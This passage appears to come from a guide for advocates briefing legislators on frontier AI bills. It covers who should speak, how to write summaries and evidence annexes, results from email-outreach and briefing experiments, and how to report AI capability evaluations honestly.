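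Advocates could also start with state legislators who have scientific training. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) cites earlier research in which such members often served as trusted sources for their colleagues. The lab planned to send these legislators briefs on AI and track what they did next.

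### Members, staff and donors

Aides take most of the meetings, so Orpheus mainly met legislative assistants and the more junior legislative correspondents, along with a few legislative directors. Those meetings led to introductions to two members of Congress. Meeting an aide instead of the member can still be useful. Fong, who once worked for Senator Mike Lee, told the Niskanen Center that he used to call Senator Pat Toomey's staff before advising Lee on finance bills, because they might have noticed something he had missed. Zelizer suspects that much cue-taking in Congress happens between aides. Aides have less authority to commit than members do, but they have more time to read and will often still be handling the subject when the text changes.

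Money affects who gets to meet someone more senior than the aide. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the first randomized field experiment on this question. CREDO, a progressive advocacy group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members from the district, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told a random set of offices that the attendees were donors and described them to the rest only as constituents.

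According to a press account quoted by Election Law Blog, 2.4 percent of offices that expected ordinary constituents made the member or chief of staff available, compared with 12.5 percent of offices that expected donors. These percentages fit 3 of 127 offices and 8 of 64, so a few meetings either way would change the ratio considerably. The attendees were not famous or especially wealthy, and Kalla and Broockman infer that big donors get meetings even more easily. But the experiment measured only access, and a meeting with the chief of staff may change nothing. Nor does the experiment show that donors' arguments are better.

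### Who should speak

The best speaker depends on what the legislator doubts. A legislator who questions whether models can help build a weapon needs to hear from someone who has tested them, while one who fears the cost of audits would learn more from a compliance officer. Evidence comparing how well different speakers persuade people about AI is scarce, so much of what follows is reasoning from the speakers' knowledge and interests.

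In Zelizer's second experiment, Zelizer gave some of the briefings himself as a caucus staffer, and an advocate, a disabled veteran who led his own interest group, gave others. Zelizer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate's by 0.7. Legislators may have discounted the advocate's briefings because they knew he wanted the bills to pass. However, each estimate has a standard error of nearly four points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Zelizer also did not attend the advocate's meetings and cannot be sure that the advocate kept to the material.

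Independent scientists have the clearest claim to neutrality because they can explain what test results show and what the tests miss without having a product to sell. But their independence is worth checking, since a professor may hold shares in an AI company or depend on its research grants. Knowing how models work also does not qualify someone to judge whether a federal auditor would do the job well. A scientist who moves from explaining models to assessing regulators without saying so gives a skeptic good reason to discount what they say about both.

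People who work at AI laboratories know things outsiders do not, such as how often their lab cuts a safety test short before a release. Current employees may be repeating their employer's position, and many own shares that regulation could affect. Former employees are freer to talk, but their information goes out of date quickly and some leave with a grievance. Documents or a second witness help with all of these problems. An advocate should also ask whether speaking would break a confidentiality agreement, because the person speaking bears that risk.

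A company head can tell a legislator whether the company could comply with a rule and what compliance would cost. An executive who asks for regulation of her own company appears to be testifying against her own interest, and people usually find such testimony more credible. Her request is weaker evidence than it seems if she has a motive skeptics suspect, such as attracting investment or burdening smaller rivals. An executive who opposes a rule has an equally obvious interest, but her cost figures may still be right, and someone should check them.

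Constituents seldom know much about training compute, but they know which issues will affect their votes. Zelizer compares his results with two experiments in other states and estimates that contact from voters had about three times the effect of briefing legislators on what a bill does. The comparison is rough because the legislatures, bills and outcomes differed.

Security officials are a natural choice to speak to a legislator whose main concern is China. They can discuss espionage, including the theft of model weights, without sounding hostile to American technology. But they may not be able to show the classified evidence behind a claim, and their careers have trained them to look for threats. Some retired officials advise defense or technology companies, and they should disclose this work.

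A skeptic who distrusts outsiders may listen only to a colleague from the same party. A Republican who hears the case for audits from Obernolte does not have to wonder whether it is a Democratic project. Such a colleague can also explain the political risk, which few scientists can. But party loyalty does not guarantee technical knowledge, and Fong's results are a reason not to rule out messengers from the other party. A Republican may find a Democrat whose bills he has often cosponsored more persuasive than a Republican he barely knows.

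### The dispute over funded AI-risk networks

Some critics object to how AI-risk advocates reached Washington. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the network steered policymakers' attention toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software. They also argued that licensing, which some people in the network favored, would protect leading AI companies, including some with ties to Open Philanthropy.

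Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan. Defenders of such programs reply that Congress is short of technical staff, that the host offices supervise the fellows, and that scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s. They add that many scientists who have never received this money share the same concerns.

Hall and Deardorff's theory strengthens the critics' case. If an office gains a free aide who knows and cares about catastrophic risk, it will probably do more work on that subject, even if nobody there changes their mind. However, industry lobbyists who supply draft amendments have the same kind of influence, and who pays an adviser does not determine whether the adviser's claims about a model are true. A legislator can ask who funds an adviser, then check the adviser's claims with an expert who has a different funder. Advocates who disclose their funding at the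 start of a meeting save her from having to find it out later.

Disclosure law also covers some funding and contacts. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, a paid advocate generally counts as a lobbyist if she makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over a three-month period, spends at least 20 percent of her time for that client on lobbying. Her firm or employer must then register unless the sums are small. American charities may lobby, but not as a substantial part of their work. Most can instead choose a spending limit that starts at 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission and never exceeds $1 million a year. Charities may not support or oppose candidates. States have their own registration rules, so an expert who can brief Congress without registering may still need to register before briefing state legislators.

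## Writing the technical document

After meeting an advocate, an aide usually has to explain the bill to people who were not there, such as the member, the legislative director or a committee lawyer. These readers want different information and have very different amounts of time. If a campaign sends them all the same forty-page report, the member will not have time to read it and the lawyer will need more detail.

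### Four documents and their readers

The member needs a one-page summary, which she may read on the way to a vote. The legislative assistant needs a longer brief, because she has to write the office's memo and answer the lobbyists who call. Specialists, such as a committee's technical staff or a professor whom a skeptical office consults, need an evidence annex to check each claim. Legislative counsel and committee lawyers need the proposed legal text and an explanation of every section. The lengths below are rough guides.

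| Document | Main reader | Length | What the reader uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill summary | Member | 1 page | Deciding whether to take the matter further |
| Staff brief | Legislative assistant, committee staff | 5 to 10 pages | Writing a memo, answering opponents |
| Evidence annex | Specialists | As long as the evidence requires | Checking claims against their sources |
| Legal text with section-by-section explanation | Legislative counsel, committee lawyers | Depends on the bill | Drafting and amending |

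The longer documents probably matter most in committee. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* draws on interviews with 24 people in and around the California legislature. They felt that nonpartisan research mattered mainly in the policy committees and that legislators underused it elsewhere. The interviews concerned health policy, and 15 of the 21 participants from legislative offices worked on the Democratic side. If AI bills follow the same pattern, the brief and the annex should reach committee staff before the markup. Members who first encounter the bill on the floor may see only the summary.

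All four documents have to explain which models the bill covers, what it requires, what hazard it addresses and the evidence for it, what the bill costs, who enforces it and where it is weak. Those for more specialized readers should go into more detail. The FRONTIER Act can serve as an example.

Few members can picture 10^26 operations, so the summary could instead explain that the heavier duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A start-up that has spent $20 million is far below that line. The exact computing threshold belongs in the brief and the legal text.

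The description of a duty should state who must do what, and by when. "Each year, a large developer must have an outside auditor check whether it followed its own safety plan" is specific enough for an aide to explain to the legislator and check with a company's lobbyist, whereas "The bill promotes accountability" is too vague to use in a memo.

For each hazard in the bill, the annex should record who ran each test, who paid for it, the model tested, the date, the number of attempts or participants, the results, and what the test could not measure. The annex should also include studies that count against the bill.

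Costs are harder to estimate, because few companies have complied with such rules for long, but a brief can at least show their scale. A developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier spends about $333 million a year on AI development. A hypothetical $5 million yearly audit would add 1.5 percent to that, not counting the cost of delay. If the audit held up a release by a month, the lost sales could be many times the auditor's fee, and opponents will raise that cost first. The brief should estimate both the audit fee and the cost of delay, or admit that nobody has a good estimate of the latter.

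The summary has to mention the strongest power in the bill, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or release. This power would alarm many skeptics more than the audits would, and a member who signed on after reading only about incident reports would have good reason to feel tricked. The summary should also describe the limits on the power right next to it, including the expiry dates and the developer's right to a hearing.

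The brief should list the bill's weaknesses and distinguish those an amendment could fix from those the sponsor has decided to accept. Advocates are often reluctant to do this, but opponents will point out the weaknesses anyway. An aide who first learns from an industry letter that the bill's threshold excludes some dangerous models will wonder what else the advocate left out.

The section-by-section explanation gives the purpose of each provision as well as its content, because counsel will probably rewrite the advocate's wording. For example, a draft might require a safety report before a developer "uses or releases" a model, and an editor might shorten this to "releases". The requirement would then no longer cover a model that the developer runs only on its own computers. If the explanation states that the section covers internal use, a lawyer can catch the mistake.

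### What happens when the documents arrive by email

Many campaigns email their documents to offices they have had no contact with. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested this approach on AI policy. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, so each version went to roughly 1,200 offices.

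The six versions of the email combined three strategies with two ways of framing the issue, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethical and social effects. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral, factual information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. All the emails invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December. Schiff and Schiff write that they counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

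Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two work equally well. The competition and ethics versions also did equally well, in both parties. Offices in better-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

Both percentages are relative to the control group, so their practical meaning depends on how many control offices engaged. A 34 percent increase could mean going from 3 offices in 100 to about 4, or from 30 to about 40. The control email may also have been a weak comparison, because a think tank's website is less useful to a busy aide than a fact sheet.

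The experiment shows even less about support for a bill, because it measured clicks and webinar attendance. An aide may attend a webinar to prepare her boss's case against regulation. The emails also predate ChatGPT and did not ask anyone to back a frontier AI bill. The useful result for an advocate is that a true story got at least as much attention as plain facts, so a summary can open with a real incident and then give the evidence.

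Few people clicked in a trial on another subject. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed one-page policy briefs on child maltreatment to 6,509 state legislators in March 2021, and sent a second email two weeks later. One group received figures for their own state, including the cost of maltreatment to its public services. A second group received the state figures without the costs, and a control group received national figures without costs. The table shows the results of the first email.

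| Version of the brief | Opened the email | Clicked on the brief | Asked to consult the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| State figures only | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| National figures only | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

Mentioning economic impact in the subject line seems to have made more people open the email, but it did not make more of them read the brief. Even the increase in opening rates is uncertain. Purtle et al. assigned whole states to each version so that colleagues would not swap emails, and legislators from the same state tend to behave alike. Once the analysis accounted for this, the differences in opening rates were no longer statistically significant.

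The extra openings came entirely from Democrats, 28.4 percent of whom opened the email about costs, compared with 19.3 percent for the control version. Among Republicans, the figures were 17.4 and 17.8 percent. In an earlier survey, legislators, especially Republicans, had rated economic evidence and local data as extremely important. Asking skeptics what they want to read is therefore a poor substitute for testing which emails they open.

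Clever wording can also reduce attention. In *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers’ attention to climate change*, Loria, Pugel and colleagues (2025) ran four randomized trials of a climate fact sheet, each with between 6,642 and 7,620 recipients. They tried appeals to social norms, an emphasis on numbers, and emotional language, but a plain message drew more clicks in all four trials.

This seems to conflict with Schiff and Schiff's result, but the control groups differed. Loria and colleagues' control message still offered the fact sheet, while Schiff and Schiff's offered only information about the sender. Offices may respond to useful material and dislike embellishment, which would fit both results. Climate is a more partisan subject than AI was in 2021, which might also account for the difference.

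Some offices cannot be reached by email, regardless of its content. *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* (Pugel, 2021) tracked five research emails sent to about 3,000 state legislators and found that 46 percent opened none of them. Another 19 percent always opened them quickly, and the rest opened only a few. Party made no difference, but senior legislators engaged less than junior ones. Committee chairs are usually senior, so the legislators a campaign most needs are among the hardest to reach by email.

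Targeting helps somewhat. In four further trials described in Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *Advancing relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis*, engagement rose most often when senders put the legislator's name or district in the subject line or chose recipients by committee assignment.

In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) looked at what legislators later said in public, not only at clicks. They randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails with research fact sheets during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, with 1,016 others as a control group. The emails came from the researchers who had written the fact sheets, on topics that legislative staff had asked about. Each one led to about two substantive exchanges on average, such as a meeting or a request to testify.

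Legislators who got the emails published 24 percent more social media posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research. They averaged 1.59 such posts over 16 months, compared with 1.36 in the control group. About 70 percent of the whole sample published none. Scott and colleagues did not study votes or check whether the posts used the research correctly. The control group received no emails, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the fact sheets from that of the conversations that followed.

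Two of these papers also show why an annex should not rely on abstracts. Purtle and colleagues' abstract says an opening rate of 22.8 percent is 42.6 percent higher than one of 14.8 percent, but it is 54 percent higher. The smaller figure comes from dividing the gap by the average of the two rates. Scott and colleagues' abstract reports 31 percent fewer posts about producing new research, but the results table gives a ratio of 0.31, which means 69 percent fewer. An opposing expert could find either mistake in a few minutes and use it to discredit the whole document. Giving both rates beside any percentage change makes such errors easier to catch.

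### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

A technical document is more likely to persuade legislators when someone in power has asked for it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California frontier AI bill, in September 2024, he announced that a group of experts would help the state develop a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks, and released the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June.

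The report does not endorse or oppose any bill. It draws on the history of other industries, including tobacco, where companies hid what they knew about the harm their products caused. It recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to assess models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state set up a system for reporting adverse events. It treats training compute as a useful first filter for deciding which models to cover, but advises lawmakers to combine it with other measures.

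The choice of leaders probably helped with skeptics. Li had publicly criticized SB 1047, so the bill's opponents could not easily dismiss the report as an attempt to revive it. She had also co-founded an AI company, which gave the industry's critics a reason to read the report carefully.

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, cited the report when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025. The law's opening findings mention the working group, and Newsom referred to its recommendations when he signed the bill that September. The main duties SB 53 imposes all fit the report's advice.

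The evidence does not establish that the report produced the law. Wiener needed the signature of the governor who had commissioned the report, so he had a reason to follow and cite it whether or not it changed his mind. New York legislators were also reaching similar ideas without it, and passed the first version of the RAISE Act a few days before the final California report came out. SB 53 became law without compulsory outside audits, although the report had argued for third-party assessment.

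The report most plausibly gave Newsom and Wiener respectable common ground after a veto, which made an agreement easier to reach and defend. Few campaigns can get a governor to commission a study, but an advocate can ask a committee chair, or preferably a skeptical member, to request one and help choose who writes it.

### Turning two findings of 2026 into plain sentences

Two results published in 2026 support different conclusions, so they are a good test of whether a brief is honest. The first comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

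In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps. The range had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off alarms in a real company carried no penalty. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

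The second result is from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026. The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

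These percentages are consistent with 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly -9 to 6 percentage points. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. But none of those differences was statistically significant either.

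A staff brief could put the two findings like this:

> In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had taken over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the test does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. In a 2025 trial, 153 beginners tried laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5 percent of those who could use AI finished the main tasks, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but so few people finished that it could have missed a moderate one, and it did not test newer models.

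Each paragraph keeps the study's design, main number and most important limit. An aide can read both in under a minute, and a specialist would find nothing to correct. The cell culture result and the confidence intervals can go in the annex.

If the brief left out the second paragraph, it would describe a successful cyberattack and then say that the FRONTIER Act covers both cyber and biological weapons. Every sentence would be true, but a member would assume that the evidence for the two hazards was about equally strong. The omission would be especially serious because the act's definition of catastrophic risk refers to help with weapons "beyond what is publicly available", and the trial measured something close to that by comparing AI with the internet alone.

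An opponent could mislead just as easily by quoting only the 5 and 7 percent figures and concluding that AI does not help with biological weapons. The trial did not rule out a benefit, did not include trained biologists, and used models that several companies have since replaced. Still, a skeptic can fairly say that the biological part of the bill rests on weaker experimental evidence than the cyber part, and an advocate should concede this before being asked.

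### How technical documents fail

Test scores go out of date quickly. In March 2026, the UK institute published results for seven models on the same simulated company network, and the best single run had reached 22 of the 32 steps. A brief that called this the limit of what AI could do would have been wrong by May, because Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in April. Old scores can understate what current models can do, or describe a flaw that developers have since fixed. Every score therefore needs the model's name and the date beside it, and someone should check for newer results before each meeting.

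Jargon can obscure what a number means, even for a careful reader. AI researchers often report "pass@10", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. A writer could describe this model as "scoring 97 percent" or as "failing seven times out of ten". A plain brief gives the success rate for a single attempt, then explains why repeated attempts matter, for instance because an attacker can keep trying.

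Other terms are confusing because they sound familiar. "Weights" and "alignment" have everyday meanings that will mislead an aide, and "safety" may make a member think of children's use of chatbots. The drafter should define such words where they first appear, or replace them. The drafter can test the summary by asking someone who works on another subject, such as farm policy, to read it and then explain the bill from memory.

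The most damaging mistake is a definition that an opponent can discredit in public. Engineers estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters it uses for each token by the number of training tokens (fragments of text), then multiplying the result by six. A model that uses one trillion parameters per token and is trained on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train, just below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes 1.02 × 10^26 and is covered. The two models would have nearly the same abilities, so a witness at a hearing could ask a sponsor why only one is dangerous.

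The sponsor can reasonably answer that any numerical limit, such as a speed limit, treats some similar cases differently. Other objections are harder to answer. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, and obtain much of the large model's ability with far less compute. Counting later fine-tuning raises the opposite problem. Unless the text says whose operations count, a university that slightly modifies a very large, freely available model might cross the threshold because of computation that somebody else did.

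A campaign can look for these problems before its opponents do. It can ask an engineer who dislikes the bill to describe a dangerous model that the definition misses and a harmless project that it covers, then check both against the bill's text with a lawyer. Some gaps will need an amendment. Any that the sponsor decides to leave open belong in the brief's list of weaknesses, along with the sponsor's reason.

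## Holding an expert briefing

In a briefing, an expert can hear a legislator's doubts and answer them immediately. Much of the public advice on AI briefings comes from three advocates describing their own meetings. García Martínez briefed UK parliamentarians for ControlAI, typically in 45-minute meetings. Orpheus had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in 2023 and discusses them with hath. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a now-closed Washington advocacy group, and counted 406 congressional meetings in less than two years.

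All three accounts are self-reports without a comparison group, and Green-Lowe wrote his to raise money. They are useful for learning how meetings go, but they are weak evidence that the meetings changed anyone's position. Experiments provide better evidence on that question, though most of them are on subjects other than AI.

### Preparing

The expert should first decide what to ask for, because the request determines which facts the office needs. If she wants a committee lawyer to change a definition, she has to bring the new wording. If she wants a member to cosponsor the bill, she needs to know who else has signed on.

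Rehearsal helps. Orpheus practiced on policymakers who were already acquaintances, asked them for blunt criticism, and used lower-stakes meetings to improve. García Martínez keeps about 80 percent of her pitch the same and uses the rest to try new arguments. She tries these on staff first, because staff are more candid than parliamentarians about what they did not understand.

Offices also want to know who supports and opposes a bill, because most prefer to back bills that could pass. Green-Lowe says one of the most common questions his group heard was what some other organization thought of its policy. An expert should be able to name the bill's main opponents and fairly explain their best reason for opposing it.

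Briefing in pairs, as García Martínez usually did, is easier because one person can listen and take notes while the other talks. The notes should be brief. She once wrote so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy, perhaps because they had said something they did not want repeated.

### From the opening question to the follow-up

Orpheus usually began by asking whether staffers had questions about AI or would rather hear about the Center for AI Safety's work. Most asked Orpheus to start, which revealed little about them. A narrower question, such as "What have you heard about this bill, and what bothers you about it?", is harder to deflect. If the member answers that audits would hurt a company in her district, the expert can skip explaining how models work and spend the time on audits.

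The expert then describes the problem in words the member could repeat to a constituent. García Martínez uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built." Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a model learns its abilities from large amounts of data, so its developers can't tell what it will do just by reading the code. This explanation takes about thirty seconds and shows why a bill would require testing.

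One well-chosen result is usually enough evidence for a first meeting. The expert can explain the result and its main limitation, then hand over the longer documents. A list of famous people worried about AI shows that informed people take the danger seriously, but not how the harm would happen.

The expert can describe the bill as the one-page summary does, including the strongest power it gives the government. The staffers Orpheus met often asked how Congress could regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China, so the expert should expect both questions at this point. Orpheus later regretted not bringing draft legislation.

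The expert should ask for one action that the legislator has the power to take. In December 2026, asking a House member to cosponsor the FRONTIER Act achieves little, because the bill lapses in a few weeks. Asking her to be an original cosponsor when it returns in January is more useful. A committee chair can schedule a hearing, and a British backbencher can put a written question to a minister. After asking, the expert should stay silent until the member answers. If she declines, the expert can ask why and then request something smaller, such as a meeting with the aide who handles AI.

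Asking a legislator to support a particular bill usually counts as lobbying. An expert whose employer forbids lobbying can still explain the evidence and answer technical questions. She should say at the start that she cannot take a position on the bill.

The expert should send a follow-up message within a day or two, with the promised documents and answers to any questions left open in the meeting. García Martínez advises persistence when parliamentarians don't reply, and reports that nobody has been angry with her for it. She also asks at the end of a meeting which colleague might be interested. Green-Lowe's group tried to meet with most of the congressional staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. Regular contact lets the expert tell an office when the bill's text has changed.

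### Fifteen minutes or an hour

A member of Congress may offer 15 minutes, while committee staff may spend an hour on the same bill. The table suggests how to divide the time, based on what each listener has to do afterwards and not on any experiment.

| Part of the briefing | 15 minutes with a member | An hour with committee staff |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | 3 minutes: what worries her about the bill | 5 minutes: what the committee plans and which objections it has heard |
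| Problem | 2 minutes: one hazard | 5 minutes: every hazard the bill names |
| Evidence | 3 minutes: one result and its main limit | 15 minutes: methods, contrary studies, what nobody has tested |
| Bill | 3 minutes: who must do what, and the strongest power | 25 minutes: the text, section by section |
| Ask and reply | 4 minutes: one action | 10 minutes: specific wording and the next contact |

Votes often interrupt meetings with members. If a vote is called five minutes in, the expert should go straight to the request and offer to finish with the aide. With committee staff, the more likely problem is a question the expert can't answer. A policy specialist could bring an engineer, and an engineer could bring someone who has drafted legislation. The expert can also say "I don't know" and send the answer later.

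According to García Martínez, British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Parliamentarians therefore often need the fuller explanation themselves, whereas in Washington an aide would get it.

### Whether to lead with extinction risk

Advocates disagree about whether to open with the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or with harms that are nearer and easier to demonstrate.

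García Martínez opens by quoting a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", then hands over the list of signatories. It includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She reasons that parliamentarians have little cause to believe a stranger from a campaign group but will want to know what worries these people. About a third of the lawmakers she met endorsed such strong wording, although ControlAI had been warned that none ever would. She also thinks that advocates who believe in the danger owe it to legislators to say so.

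Orpheus took the other approach in 2023, mentioning loss of control as one item in a longer list, and now thinks this was a mistake. In a later review of the dialogue, Orpheus argues that Washington's usual response to a dangerous technology is to develop it before its adversaries do. That response makes sense if the main danger is a hostile country with better AI, but it makes the problem worse if developers cannot control their own systems. A senator who has heard only about enemies misusing AI could reasonably conclude that American companies should move faster.

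There are good reasons for an expert to open with a nearer risk than extinction. No test measures the probability of extinction, and experts' estimates of it differ enormously, so a skeptic who rejects that claim may stop listening to the rest. Most frontier AI bills don't depend on the claim either. For example, a large cyberattack could meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk without endangering humanity. An expert who opens with extinction and then asks for yearly audits may also be asked why an audit would be enough to address so great a danger.

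More immediate topics can also attract people who would not come to a meeting about catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy held panels on AI and music, education, or national security, mainly to meet new staffers. Green-Lowe says that a close discussion of almost any aspect of AI brought up some of its more serious risks. But a staffer who came to hear about music may feel misled if the panel was mostly a way to raise another subject.

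In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Reading about catastrophic risks made Americans and Britons more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. The result may not carry over to a legislative office, where working on one bill leaves less time for others.

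García Martínez's results can't settle the dispute because no comparable group of parliamentarians heard a different opening. It is safest to choose an opening that fits the bill. An expert who wants Congress to ban superintelligence should lead with loss of control or extinction, because that is the reason for the ban. If the bill requires incident reports, she can open with cyberattacks and add that she also worries about extinction, for which the evidence is less direct. The member then knows what the expert believes and can decide how much weight to give it.

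### How briefings go wrong

Advocates easily mistake politeness for agreement. Green-Lowe notes that offices will often meet an unwelcome group once or twice because refusing would cause more offense. Compliments and nods are therefore very weak evidence of interest. Introducing the group to a colleague, asking for comments on a draft or signing something publicly is better evidence, because it takes effort or carries political risk. Green-Lowe reports that three offices accepted his group's edits to their bills, but he keeps their names confidential, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

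Overclaiming is harder to repair. Suppose an expert says that AI already lets beginners make viruses, and the aide then reads about the 2025 laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI. The aide will doubt everything else the expert said, including what was true. Quotations cause similar trouble. García Martínez cites a podcast in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that people understand "maybe" 3 percent of how AI systems work. The guess fairly illustrates how little developers know, but nobody measured the 3 percent. An expert who discovers a mistake after the meeting should correct it the same day, even if the correction weakens her case.

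Some briefings go well but lead to nothing because nobody asked the member to do anything. The aide reports a pleasant conversation about AI, and the member has no decision to make. Green-Lowe argues that if advocates cannot tell Congress exactly what they want, members probably won't work it out. Asking also tests whether a friendly office agrees, which may be why some advocates put it off.

### Zelizer's first experiment

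Experiments avoid the problem of polite audiences by comparing what legislators do. Zelizer ran his first one in the lower house of a southern state while working for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs. It covered 76 of the 99 members and 16 veterans' bills, or 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. For each legislator, he drew four bills at random and discussed them in a one-on-one meeting. This produced 304 briefed pairs and 912 unbriefed ones.

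All 76 legislators agreed to meet. Zelizer saw 74 in person, briefed one by phone and spoke to another's assistant. For each bill, he brought a page listing the sponsors, the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1 percent of the other bills. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 9.6. Across the 76 meetings, that comes to about 16 more signatures than Zelizer would have expected without the briefings, with an interval from three to 29.

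One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings on it were critical. Of the legislators he had not briefed on the bill, 78 percent cosponsored it and 93 percent voted for it. Both figures were about 16 points lower among those he had briefed. These percentages are consistent with groups of 55 unbriefed and 21 briefed legislators, so three or four votes account for the difference in voting. Zelizer also singled the bill out after seeing the results, and by his own standard errors neither drop is statistically significant in a conventional two-sided test. This is suggestive evidence that an honest briefing can reduce support for a bad bill.

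The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some briefed legislators may have opposed the bill because of a flaw it no longer had. This is a good reason to contact offices again after an amendment.

The flawed bill also obscures the briefings' effect on the other 15 bills. Zelizer's figures imply that it received 56 of the experiment's 115 signatures, mostly because its sponsor asked for cosponsors during the floor debate. On the other 15, legislators signed about 3.6 percent of the time without a briefing and 9.9 percent with one.

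Briefings worked best on legislators who often cosponsored the sponsor's other bills, but this pattern was statistically significant only when Zelizer used cosponsorships from the same session as the briefings. With cosponsorships from the previous session, which his briefings could not have influenced, the pattern was about half as strong and could easily have been chance.

Zelizer concludes that legislators learned something from the briefings that they weren't getting elsewhere. If the briefings had only reminded legislators that the bills existed, they should have mattered less for bills that reached the floor, where everyone would hear about them. But the effect was nearly the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the rest (5.2 points).

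The legislators may have had few other places to learn about veterans' issues. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans' group, and the legislature had abolished its veterans committee some years earlier. Frontier AI has plenty of lobbyists on both sides, so one more briefing would probably teach legislators less.

Group meetings may help win support across party lines. In a third experiment, Zelizer had a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discuss randomly chosen bills. Cosponsorship of those bills rose, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. He could not fully explain this pattern, because the theory behind the one-on-one briefings predicts the reverse.

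### Unwelcome evidence

Evidence for AI regulation may conflict with what a legislator believes about government. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) tested whether officials accept such evidence by surveying state and local policymakers across the United States and showing them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were likely to be unwelcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Lee compared officials who saw a finding with those who did not, and the same officials' answers before and after seeing it. In both comparisons, beliefs and policy preferences moved toward the evidence, whether or not it suited the official's party.

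Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's published code and got his results with only minor discrepancies, which makes a calculation error unlikely. They did not repeat the survey, so a new sample of officials might respond differently.

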